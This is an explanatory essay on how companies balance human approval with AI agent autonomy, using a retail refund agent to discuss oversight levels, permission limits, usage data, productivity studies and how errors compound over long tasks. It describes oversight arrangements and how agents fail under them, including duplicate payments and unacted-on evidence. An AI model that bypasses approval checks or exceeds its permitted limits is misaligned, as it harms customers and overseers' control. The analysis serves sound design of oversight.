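# Human control and agent autonomy in companies' AI decisions

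## What does it mean for people to control an AI system's decisions?

Businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. Some systems give advice, such as a contract summary or a suggested reply, and an employee decides what to do with it. Others carry out part of the business themselves, by changing a customer's record, ordering stock or sending money. Human control over advice is fairly easy to picture, since nothing happens until somebody acts on it. Control over a system that acts takes more forms, and a company has to decide for each step whether a person must approve the action first, only watches it, or does neither. Engineers have graded such arrangements since the 1970s, when the machines were remotely controlled undersea vehicles.

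For example, a retailer might use an AI system to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked, the system reads the complaint, looks up the order, applies the retailer's refund policy, decides whether to give a refund, pays it if so, and replies to the customer.

### Models, agents and workflows

The system is built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that takes text in and produces text in return. On its own, the model can draft a letter about a kettle, but it cannot look up the order or move any money. The retailer therefore connects it to tools, which are pieces of software that fetch data or change something. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request (refund this order, $40), ordinary code runs the request, and the result goes back into the model's input. An AI system with tools that let it take actions is an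 AI agent. The step between the request and its execution is important for control because the retailer's own code can hold a payment at that point, refuse it or show it to an employee.

A separate question is who or what picks the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) makes a distinction that is now in common use between workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the path and calls a model at some points along it, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools. Plainer names for the two are "fixed workflow" and "agentic workflow".

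The retailer could build its refund system either way. In a fixed workflow, code has a model sort each e-mail (refund request, technical question, something else), then has a model extract the order number. The code then fetches the order, has a model compare the case with the policy, and pays or refuses the refund. Every complaint goes through the same steps. If the kettle was in the second of two parcels and the first went missing, the system won't check the courier's records unless the sequence includes a step for it.

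In an agentic workflow, the model receives the complaint and a list of tools, picks one, reads the result and picks again, until it closes the case or reaches a limit such as a maximum number of rounds. It might check the courier's records, ask for a photograph, or find that the same customer had a refund for the same kettle in March. This lets the retailer handle cases that nobody planned for, but it can no longer list beforehand the steps a case will involve. Anthropic names customer support, including refunds, as one of two especially promising uses of agents. However, it generally advises using the simplest design that works, because fixed workflows are more predictable, and agents cost more and can compound their own errors.

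Not everyone uses the words this way. Simon Willison, in a blog entry also titled *Building effective agents*, praised the guide for defining its terms, since most people who say "agent" seem to assume everyone else shares their definition. Two years later, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still find no widely accepted one. They compare Anthropic's definition with OpenAI's, which describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A fixed workflow that pays refunds overnight with no staff present would arguably be an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's. So a company that writes a rule for "agents" should say whether it means systems that act, choose their own steps, or run without staff.

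### One refund, three arrangements

Research on cooperation between people and machines, such as *Beyond Levels of Automation*, uses the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" for different degrees of human involvement and control. All three can be applied to the example of the cracked kettle.

With a human in the loop, the agent does everything up to the payment and then stops. An employee receives an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse this one action. It shows the order, the amount and the agent's reason. No money moves until the employee answers, so if a complaint arrives on a Saturday night and the office opens on Monday, the customer waits at least until then.

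With a human on the loop, the agent pays refunds immediately while an employee watches a running list of them. The employee can stop the agent or try to recover a payment that looks wrong. Control then depends on how soon the employee notices a mistake and whether the retailer can still get the money back.

When people are out of the loop, the agent pays refunds and nobody monitors individual cases. A manager may see the monthly total and notice if refunds suddenly triple, but is unlikely to spot one kettle that should not have been refunded.

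Companies can set human control separately for each step an agent takes, so one case can involve several arrangements. Few retailers would want staff to approve every order lookup, but the same retailers may well want staff to approve payments. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes two ways to involve a person, checkpoints and escalation. At a checkpoint, the agent always pauses at a step the designers chose in advance, however confident its output looks. In escalation, the agent decides to hand a case to an employee, for example when a customer complains about a kettle but the photograph shows a toaster. With checkpoints, the retailer knows exactly which steps its staff will review. Escalation saves staff time on ordinary cases, but it works only if the agent recognises the cases it should not handle, and the paper warns that handovers that are too frequent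 or too vague reduce trust in the system.

### Two scales of autonomy

Researchers have built finer divisions than in/on/out. The best-known early scale, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), was Sheridan and Verplank's, which had ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate, and how far. They split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

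The refund agent's level of automation could plausibly vary by stage. The agent gathers information fully automatically, pulling up the order, the courier's records and the photograph. It also analyzes the information automatically, but marks doubtful cases. It decides refunds up to $100 itself and only recommends a decision on larger ones. It always sends the money and the letter automatically, even when an employee has made the decision.

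Human control at any of the four stages also depends on the stages before it, which the phrase "human in the loop" tends to hide. An employee who approves a $400 refund controls the third stage, but works from what the agent produced in the first two. If the agent never fetched the courier's records, the employee decides from an incomplete file and may have no way to tell. Parasuraman and colleagues note in their abstract that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. In this case, an employee who used to investigate complaints now reads summaries of them.

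The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in a text hosted by STS Roundtable, objects to the older habit of placing a whole system on a single scale. He argues that such a scale covers only situations in which more automation must mean less human control, and he thinks even the four stages imply that full automation is the goal. The refund agent supports his first point. An agent that collects every relevant record in seconds and leaves the decision to an employee may give her more control than she had when she searched for the records by hand. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

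The second scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. If the refund agent's user is an employee of the retailer, the roles are as follows.

| Level and role | How the refund proceeds | What the employee can do |
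|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The employee runs the case and calls on the agent to find the order or draft the letter | Everything; the agent takes no action unless the employee asks for it or approves it |
| 2. Collaborator | The two divide the case between them | Edit the agent's work and take over at any moment |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the employee's judgement, for example on whether the crack looks like transport damage | Give advice, pause the agent, request changes; perhaps no direct takeover |
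| 4. Approver | The agent handles the case and comes back only when it is stuck or needs sign-off, for example on the payment | Allow or refuse, and name in advance the actions that need approval |
| 5. Observer | The agent finishes every case | Read the logs; switch the whole agent off |

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request for the agent's services. Taken literally, that is the customer with the broken kettle. The example puts the employee in the user's role instead, because a retailer would be unwise to let customers approve their own refunds. The scale suits a personal assistant, where the same person makes the request and bears the consequences, but it needs this adjustment wherever a company's agent deals with outsiders.

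The refund agent is at level 4 when a person must approve the payment and everything else is automatic. Removing the approval prompt moves it towards level 5, where the amount of human control left depends on whose definition is used. In the original scheme, the observer has only an emergency switch that stops all activity, so an employee who spots one bad refund must either shut down the entire agent or let it carry on. Safin and Balta adapt the same five levels but let the observer intervene, which is closer to what most people mean by a human on the loop. The numbers also differ between schemes, so an agent's level means little without the name of the scale. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) counts from 0 to 4. It places an agent that prepares an action for a person to approve at level 2, and the execution of high-impact workflows under continuous monitoring at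 level 4.

### Ability, permission and responsibility

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a less capable one run alone on a narrow task. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, turn this into a procedure for companies. They start from the example of an employee who is able to do something but still needs a signature. They rate a system on five levels of what it can do and five levels of what it is allowed to do, and the first rating sets a ceiling for the second. Reviewers then weigh the possible impact, whether the company can undo the actions, who is accountable and which safeguards exist. If they find the risk unacceptable, they choose a lower level of permission, and if it is still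 unacceptable at the lowest level, they send the system back for redesign.

ExxonMobil gives two of its AI systems less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could do this by itself, but a person supervises it and approves consequential repairs because a bad repair can corrupt other data further along. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision but is only allowed to advise, because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues explain the reasons for these limits but do not measure what the limits prevented. The cases are therefore evidence that a company can rate a system's capability and its permitted autonomy separately, but they do not show whether doing so reduces harm.

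A retailer's refund agent can probably assess a claim for a $2,000 laptop about as well as one for a kettle, but the retailer may still let it pay only up to $100 without an employee's approval. If that limit is written only in the agent's instructions, it works only as long as the model follows them. The retailer can enforce the limit whatever the model outputs by adding a check to the payment tool that rejects any larger amount an employee hasn't approved.

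Permission also covers what Feng and colleagues call agency, the range of things an agent has the means to do. In their example, an agent that has only a calculator and runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy but very little agency. Safin and Balta grade agency by what it takes to undo an action. Looking up an order changes nothing, and a pending refund that staff can still edit is easy to reverse. Payments belong in their top category, along with final submissions and changes to authoritative records. They add that whether a company can reverse an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. An employee's approval may make a wrong payment less likely, but it doesn't make the money easier to recover.

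Control also raises the question of who answers for the result. Suppose the agent sends $900 to a fraudster. One company trained the model, another may have built the agent around it, the retailer set the limits, and perhaps an employee clicked "approve". A policy brief from interface, a European think tank, calls this the problem of "many hands" and adds that agents' unpredictability makes it hard to show that anyone could have prevented the harm. Legal responsibility is a separate subject, but a company can decide in advance who is responsible internally. deVadoss's definition of a business agent includes an owner, a record of what the agent did and a route for handing cases to people. Zheng and colleagues would limit an agent's autonomy to what the organisation is prepared to answer for.

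These three questions can have different answers. An employee who must approve 500 refunds a day is formally responsible for them but may not have time to exercise any control. The engineer who wrote the payment limit has control over all of those refunds, but may never be held responsible for them.

### Control before and after the decision

That engineer's position shows why approval is only one part of control. Before the first complaint arrives, people at the retailer have decided the refund policy, which tools the agent gets, how much it may pay out and how its success is measured. The measure of success is easy to get wrong. Generous refunds will look like good performance if the retailer judges the agent by how quickly it closes complaints, and refusals will look good if it judges the agent by money saved. An employee who checks single cases against the policy may find nothing wrong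 either way, because the problem is in the measure.

This early work matters more when an agent has more autonomy. At the fourth of the five permission levels that Zheng and colleagues describe, people set goals, success criteria and limits in advance and do not approve individual actions. Zheng and colleagues expect failures at this level to come more often from faulty design or specification than from mistakes in execution. If a policy omits opened goods, for example, the agent will make the same mistake in every case that involves them, at whatever speed it works.

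Correction happens after the agent has acted. The retailer can recover a payment, apologise, reopen a case, lower the limit, rewrite the policy or change the agent itself. To do any of this, it needs a record of what the agent read and did, and somebody has to notice the error. A mistaken payment leaves a trace in the accounts, but no money moves when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, so the retailer will not find out unless the customer writes again or an employee reviews a sample of closed cases.

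## What is the case for giving agents more autonomy?

Most agents at work today still have a person overseeing them. The case for more autonomy is that companies could reduce this oversight, at least for some steps, and get more done without much more harm. How far they could reduce it depends on how much autonomy they already allow, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures on that.

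### How much autonomy agents have now

Anthropic used two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made through its API, which other companies use to build agents with its models. The second came from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Privacy rules kept them from reading most of the underlying material, so they had a Claude model classify each tool call by whether a person was involved, whether anyone could undo the action and how risky it was.

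By that count, 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible, such as an e-mail to a customer. Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound, because in manual checks Claude sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. The estimates could also miss people Anthropic can't see, such as a retailer's staff who review refunds in their own software after the agent has finished.

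The 0.8% is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts calls, and a case can contain many of them. If the refund agent makes nine lookups and one payment for each cracked kettle, only a tenth of its calls are hard to undo, but every refund includes one. The sample also gives extra weight to work that takes many calls, such as programming, which made up nearly half of it. Customer service, finance and e-commerce each made up a few per cent at most.

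In the Claude Code records, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9% (a turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops). Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users watch the agent instead of approving each step, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. That seems plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may just have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who get through 750 sessions in a few months are unusual users to begin with.

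The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

These figures are already out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, so a permission classifier checks each action and a person doesn't have to (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Around the same time, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permission checks switched off. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, published on Anthropic's product site, that the time between interruptions is nine times what it was under the old default.

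*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined products rather than usage. It documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and placed them on the five-level scale, on which the user's role runs from operator to observer. Chat assistants mostly sat at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents at 4 or 5. On business platforms, the kind a retailer would probably use for refunds, an employee keeps close control while setting up the agent, but the agent often works at levels 3 to 5 once it is running. On six of these platforms, an event such as an incoming e-mail can start the agent, which then finishes the task with nobody involved.

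Twenty of the 30 products document a way to pause or stop the agent. On some business platforms the only choice is to stop every agent at once. Staufer and colleagues worked mainly from public documents and ran no tests, so the index records what products permit, not how many customers run them at level 5.

Surveys suggest that many companies are still cautious. Roy (2026), an analyst at S&P Global's 451 Research, reports that 46% of organisations use AI for "decision optimization", meaning software that finds the best action within limits such as a budget. Only 22% have a deployment that runs with little or no routine human involvement. Yet 36% say they automate financial transactions from end to end, so respondents presumably don't count every automated payment as decision optimisation. These figures are not counts of AI agents, because decision optimisation includes ordinary mathematical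 models. The share of enterprises that fully trusted their own AI's predictions also fell, from a quarter in 2023 to 17% in 2026.

Agents are spreading faster at larger companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. These numbers measure autonomy only indirectly, because a company can scale an agent that asks permission for everything.

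### Why companies might want fewer approvals

An agent that waits for approval can go no faster than the person who gives it. Suppose the refund agent can prepare 1,000 cases a day and an employee needs three minutes to check one. In eight hours she clears 160. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, an economics working paper, write this limit as

usable output = min(*a*, *φh*)

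where *a* is what the AI produces, *h* is the time a person spends on review, and *φ* is how much AI output that person can clear in a unit of time. Here *φ* is 20 cases an hour and *h* is eight hours, so the retailer gets 160 refunds. An agent that could prepare 2,000 cases would add nothing. The retailer can hire more reviewers, or present each case so that it is quicker to check, but a ceiling remains as long as every case needs a person. The formula also treats unreviewed output as worthless. A retailer whose agent is nearly always right about kettles has good reason to reject that assumption, and this is really where the case for autonomy starts.

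Vorwerck makes the same argument from the vendor's side, using customers as examples. She writes that human oversight becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually keeps three or four sessions going at once. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready by morning. Such an overnight run would be impractical if someone had to stay up to approve each step. Anthropic chose these customers to promote a product, so their examples show that such work is possible but give little evidence of how often it goes well.

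Delay can also cause harm. The decisions that Roy considers safe to automate include adding server capacity as traffic grows and adjusting energy use in response to demand. She picks them because they can be settled with numbers, but they would also be of little use if they waited until Monday. For refunds, urgency is often a good reason to let an agent hold money, but a weaker reason to let it pay money out. The customer with the cracked kettle may be annoyed, but she can wait until the weekend is over. A burst of 40 claims in ten minutes from accounts opened that morning can't wait. A person or a system should freeze those payments at once, and a freeze is easy to lift if it turns out to be a mistake.

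Another argument is that software applies rules more consistently than people do. One employee refunds an opened box because the customer was polite, while a colleague refuses the same request. An agent following the written policy treats the request the same way regardless of who makes it or when, and if the retailer changes the policy, the new version applies to everyone from the next case. Roy adds that simple, repetitive decisions are easier to explain to a customer or an auditor.

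This argument is convincing for the parts of a policy that ordinary code can check, such as a $100 limit or a 30-day return window. It is less convincing when a model has to judge whether a photograph shows transport damage, because its judgement may change with the wording of the customer's complaint. A retailer that mainly wants consistency will probably get more of it from a fixed workflow than from an agent that picks its own steps. The productivity studies discussed below don't measure consistency, so for now the argument rests on reasoning.

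Giving agents more autonomy also frees employees to do other work. If nine refunds in ten are routine, someone who approves all of them spends most of her day confirming the obvious and has less time for the customer whose claim makes no sense. Before Anthropic offered a tool to address this, Zhou had begun building his own, which approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Claude Code users also seem to have more to say about plans than about individual actions. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Some of that gap must exist because plans contain more to disagree with.

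Even the enthusiasts in Vorwerck's article keep control of some steps. Zhou reads every code review the agent drafts for him before it goes to colleagues. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each tool call by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. At the health technology company Garner Health, the platform engineering manager won't let the agent send messages to other people on its own. They all let agents take most actions without approval, but still require it where a mistake would reach someone else or be expensive to repair. The refund agent's $100 limit is based on the same reasoning.

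The most ambitious argument comes from Anthropic's February study, which described a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could already handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, companies are paying for supervision they don't need. In support, Anthropic notes that the longest Claude Code turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, which suggests that something other than the models' ability was changing, perhaps users' trust. It also reports that among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

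The second observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because success would also rise and interventions fall if the agent had improved and its users had responded by intervening less, leaving no ability unused. Also, a model graded which tasks succeeded.

Anthropic also compares its data with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Anthropic's data, only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand ran for longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a task would take a person and Anthropic's measures how long the agent ran. METR's tests also had no real-world consequences, and a 50% success rate would be too low for an agent that handles a retailer's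 payments.

Companies could probably give agents somewhat more autonomy, at least for easily reversed work. But a company may deliberately let a system do less than it can, as ExxonMobil does with its two systems. A better model would not by itself make those systems' mistakes any easier to undo.

### What has happened to output

If these arguments are right, companies that give agents more autonomy should get more finished work out of them. Almost all the good data come from programming, a favourable setting for agents because programmers can run new code to see whether it works and can usually undo a bad change. Anthropic's researchers note that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. Earlier studies of AI coding tools disagree widely. In experiments, developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster, but in a field study, experienced developers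 became 19% slower.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. The officer chose merged pull requests as the measure. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 merged pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

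That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is 1.46 times. About 12% came as soon as a developer began using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates of the effect of adoption, one of which was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows over time, but they don't claim to know its exact size.

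The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones stayed flat, so quality didn't visibly collapse. But this measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet and code that works now but will be hard to maintain later. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

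The study's most useful findings for thinking about autonomy are about review. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects, also finds fewer human comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI wrote the change.

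So the bottleneck was real, and the company partly dealt with it by letting changes through without human review. The researchers count this shift as part of the effect of adopting AI, so we can't tell from their estimate how much of the gain would have survived if the company had kept human review at 89%. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The lead researcher did the work at Carnegie Mellon University and has since joined Microsoft, which sells coding tools.

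Demirer, Musolff and Yang come closer to separating the effect of autonomy from the effect of AI use in general. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared three generations of tools. The first completes lines as the developer types, the second is an agent that edits code while the developer supervises, and the third is an agent that works on a task alone. They measured output in commits, the small bundles of changes that programmers save as they work.

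| Tools in use | Commits, if a developer made 100 before using AI |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 140 |
| Autocomplete and supervised agents | 240 |
| Autocomplete, supervised agents and autonomous agents | 280 |

Autonomy accounts for only part of the 180% increase in commits, because most of the increase comes before developers start using autonomous agents. Those agents add 40 commits to 240, or about a sixth. The split is rough, because people who start using autonomous agents also use supervised ones about five times as much. Demirer and colleagues therefore divide the commits by whether the agent or the developer wrote them. If an autonomous agent frees an hour in which the developer writes more code, this method credits the extra code to the supervised tools. The developers in the sample also started using their agents in 2025, and later agents may well do better.

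Much less of the extra code reached anyone. Projects rose by 50% and releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for users, by 30%. In four large app marketplaces the number of new apps increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still do the later stages, and extra code is a poor substitute for their effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where values below 1 mean that more of one input is of limited use without more of the other. With that value, even an unlimited supply of code could multiply output at the next stage by no more than

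(1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

where *θ* is the percentage by which that stage grows when the supply of code grows by 1%. If *θ* were 0.5, a number chosen here only for illustration, the limit would be about 1.26. Infinitely more code would give 26% more output.

This partly supports the bottleneck argument. The later stages include deciding what to build and launching a product, and dropping approval prompts speeds up neither. Similarly, if a retailer's customers wait five days for a refund and the bank takes four of those days, removing the employee's approval can save at most one day.

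The paper relies partly on Microsoft's internal data about GitHub Copilot, a coding tool that Microsoft sells, and at least one author has disclosed other relationships that may be relevant. The paper has not been peer-reviewed. Its main finding does little to promote the product, however, so commercial bias is less of a worry.

Anthropic says that among its team and enterprise customers who have adopted Claude Code, those who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. This is the figure that bears most directly on autonomy, because it compares people who already use the same agent. But Anthropic describes no adjustment for differences between the people who chose auto mode and those who didn't, and such differences can be very large. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the early adopters' output was already nearly two standard deviations above other developers' before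 they started using AI. Anthropic also earns more when people use Claude Code more. The 25% figure could be right, but it is not good evidence that autonomy caused the difference.

The gains are harder to find at the level of whole companies. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had any positive effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. That share was about the same a year earlier, although agents had since spread at large companies. The survey collects opinions about AI in general, so it can't show what autonomy added, and McKinsey earns money by advising companies on adopting AI. However, Tinkoff and colleagues report that service operations, which would handle refunds, is among the functions where respondents most often see lower costs.

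McKinsey also singles out 92 respondents who attribute at least 5% of earnings to AI and call its value significant. In most business functions, these respondents are more than three times as likely as others to say that their organisation is scaling agents. Nearly three-quarters of them say their organisation has fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. They are also more likely to have settled how and when a person must check a model's output. Because McKinsey chose this group by its results, the comparison can't show which of these practices helped, but the companies doing best with agents do not seem to have succeeded just by removing human oversight.

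## What is the case against letting agents run workflows alone?

An agent can get almost every step right and still get many cases wrong, because a case takes many steps and one mistake can spoil the result. Critics of autonomous agents often start with a simple calculation of this effect.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors occur independently, and a single error makes the result wrong. The chance of completing *n* steps correctly is then *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, the agent completes a 50-step task correctly only 60.5% of the time. It would get a ten-step refund, with nine lookups and one payment, right 90.4% of the time, but a retailer with 1,000 such refunds a day would still get about 96 of them wrong.

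The best reply is that agents repair some of their own mistakes. If the agent mistypes an order number, the lookup returns nothing and the agent tries again. When it catches and fixes a share *r* of its errors, its chance of success becomes

(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))^*n*

If *r* is 80%, only one step in 500 goes wrong for good, and the agent completes 90.5% of its 50-step tasks.

| Steps | Success at 99% per step, no repairs | Success if the agent repairs 80% of errors |
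|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 81.9% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 67.0% |

The 80% is only an assumption, and real agents often do worse. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs of agents that wrote software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task only 30.5% of the time. Agents writing software recovered 72% of the time, largely because failing tests and error messages alerted them to the mistake. Agents operating computers got less useful feedback and recovered 19% of the time. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their mistake in about one run in seven.

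A refund agent would probably get little help of this kind, since the payment tool reports success whether or not the customer deserved the money. Setting *r* to 72% and 19% gives success rates of about 87% and 67% over 50 steps. This uses the figures loosely, because Rahman and colleagues counted rescued runs, not repaired errors. Models that check their work without outside feedback may do no better. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites a test in which older models corrected between 17% and 27% of their own errors. The strongest model corrected the smallest share, perhaps because its few errors were the hard ones.

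Mistakes also come in clusters. In the software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time if the one before it was right, but 40.4% of the time if the one before it was wrong. Together, these rates imply an error in just under 5% of steps. If steps were independent, as *p*^*n* assumes, that average would leave about a quarter of 28-step runs (the average length in the software sample) without mistakes. The two separate rates imply about 43%. The formula therefore underestimates how many runs are clean, but the runs that do go wrong tend to contain several mistakes, each built on the last, and fixing one may not be enough.

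Repair also depends on somebody being able to undo the damage. When ordinary software fails, engineers often restore it to an earlier saved state. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that a restored agent can repeat earlier actions, including payments. Conventional payment software prevents this by attaching a key to each request and ignoring any repeat of that key. A restored agent writes its request from scratch, so the key may not match, in which case the customer with the cracked kettle gets $40 twice.

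Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough to repair the error in 35 of the 95. The sample excludes runs in which an agent repaired its mistake and succeeded, so these figures show how failures unfold but not how often they happen. A Claude model annotated the runs, though the researchers compared part of its annotation with human labels.

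### How far reliability lags behind ability

The time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of what agents can do alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is likely to succeed a given share of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about 4 hours. By either figure, requiring success 80% of the time instead of 50% shortens the task to a quarter of its length or less.

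In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that a 50% success standard does not measure reliable performance. Even an 80% success rate would be too low for an agent that pays refunds. METR does not estimate the length of tasks that agents can complete 99% of the time, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) offers a rough way to estimate the 99% horizon. It found that METR's early data fit well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. This is *p*^*n* again, with minutes in place of steps. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, this formula would give about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. The reported 80% horizon is shorter, at 3 hours 6 minutes, and drawing METR's own type of curve through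 that point and 16 hours at 50% gives about 4 minutes at 99%. Both 99% figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that very high reliability may be limited to tasks that would take a person a few minutes.

Ord has since changed his mind and thinks an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that horizon curves can't establish this. Suppose half of the tasks are easy for the agent and half are hard, and the risk within each task is constant. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the remaining runs are mostly on easy tasks, and the average risk falls even though the risk within each task stays the same. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs suggests that risk rises during a task for some models, but it relies on assumptions that the data can't verify. A company therefore shouldn't assume that an agent is less likely to fail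 once it is halfway through a job.

METR's figures may also overstate what agents can do. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that software scores all the tasks and that very few penalize a single mistake. The estimates also depend on how METR analyses the data. METR (2026) reports that one correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Newer evidence also shows that models do worse on tasks that software can't check. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, models continued to improve quickly at some tasks but were weaker where the work needed judgement. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs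 useful.

Figures from real work inside AI companies are lower still. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that, in October 2026, its agents finished 46% of those tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. These figures are for research work, and most refunds are simpler.

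One good reply to these arguments is that reliability is also improving fast. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* put the model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Mythos Preview's was nearly seven times as long, although METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements. OpenAI's success rate on the longer research tasks rose from 13% to 35% in seven months. Another good reply is that a refund takes an employee only minutes, and agents are most reliable on short tasks.

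But agents can fail even at short everyday tasks. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, citing TechCrunch, describes a test called ShellBench that gave each agent the same personal tasks three times. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases.

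### One fault in thousands of cases

An agent can also fail repeatedly at the same kind of task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the refund agent is similar, its average success rate could hide a type of complaint that it nearly always gets wrong.

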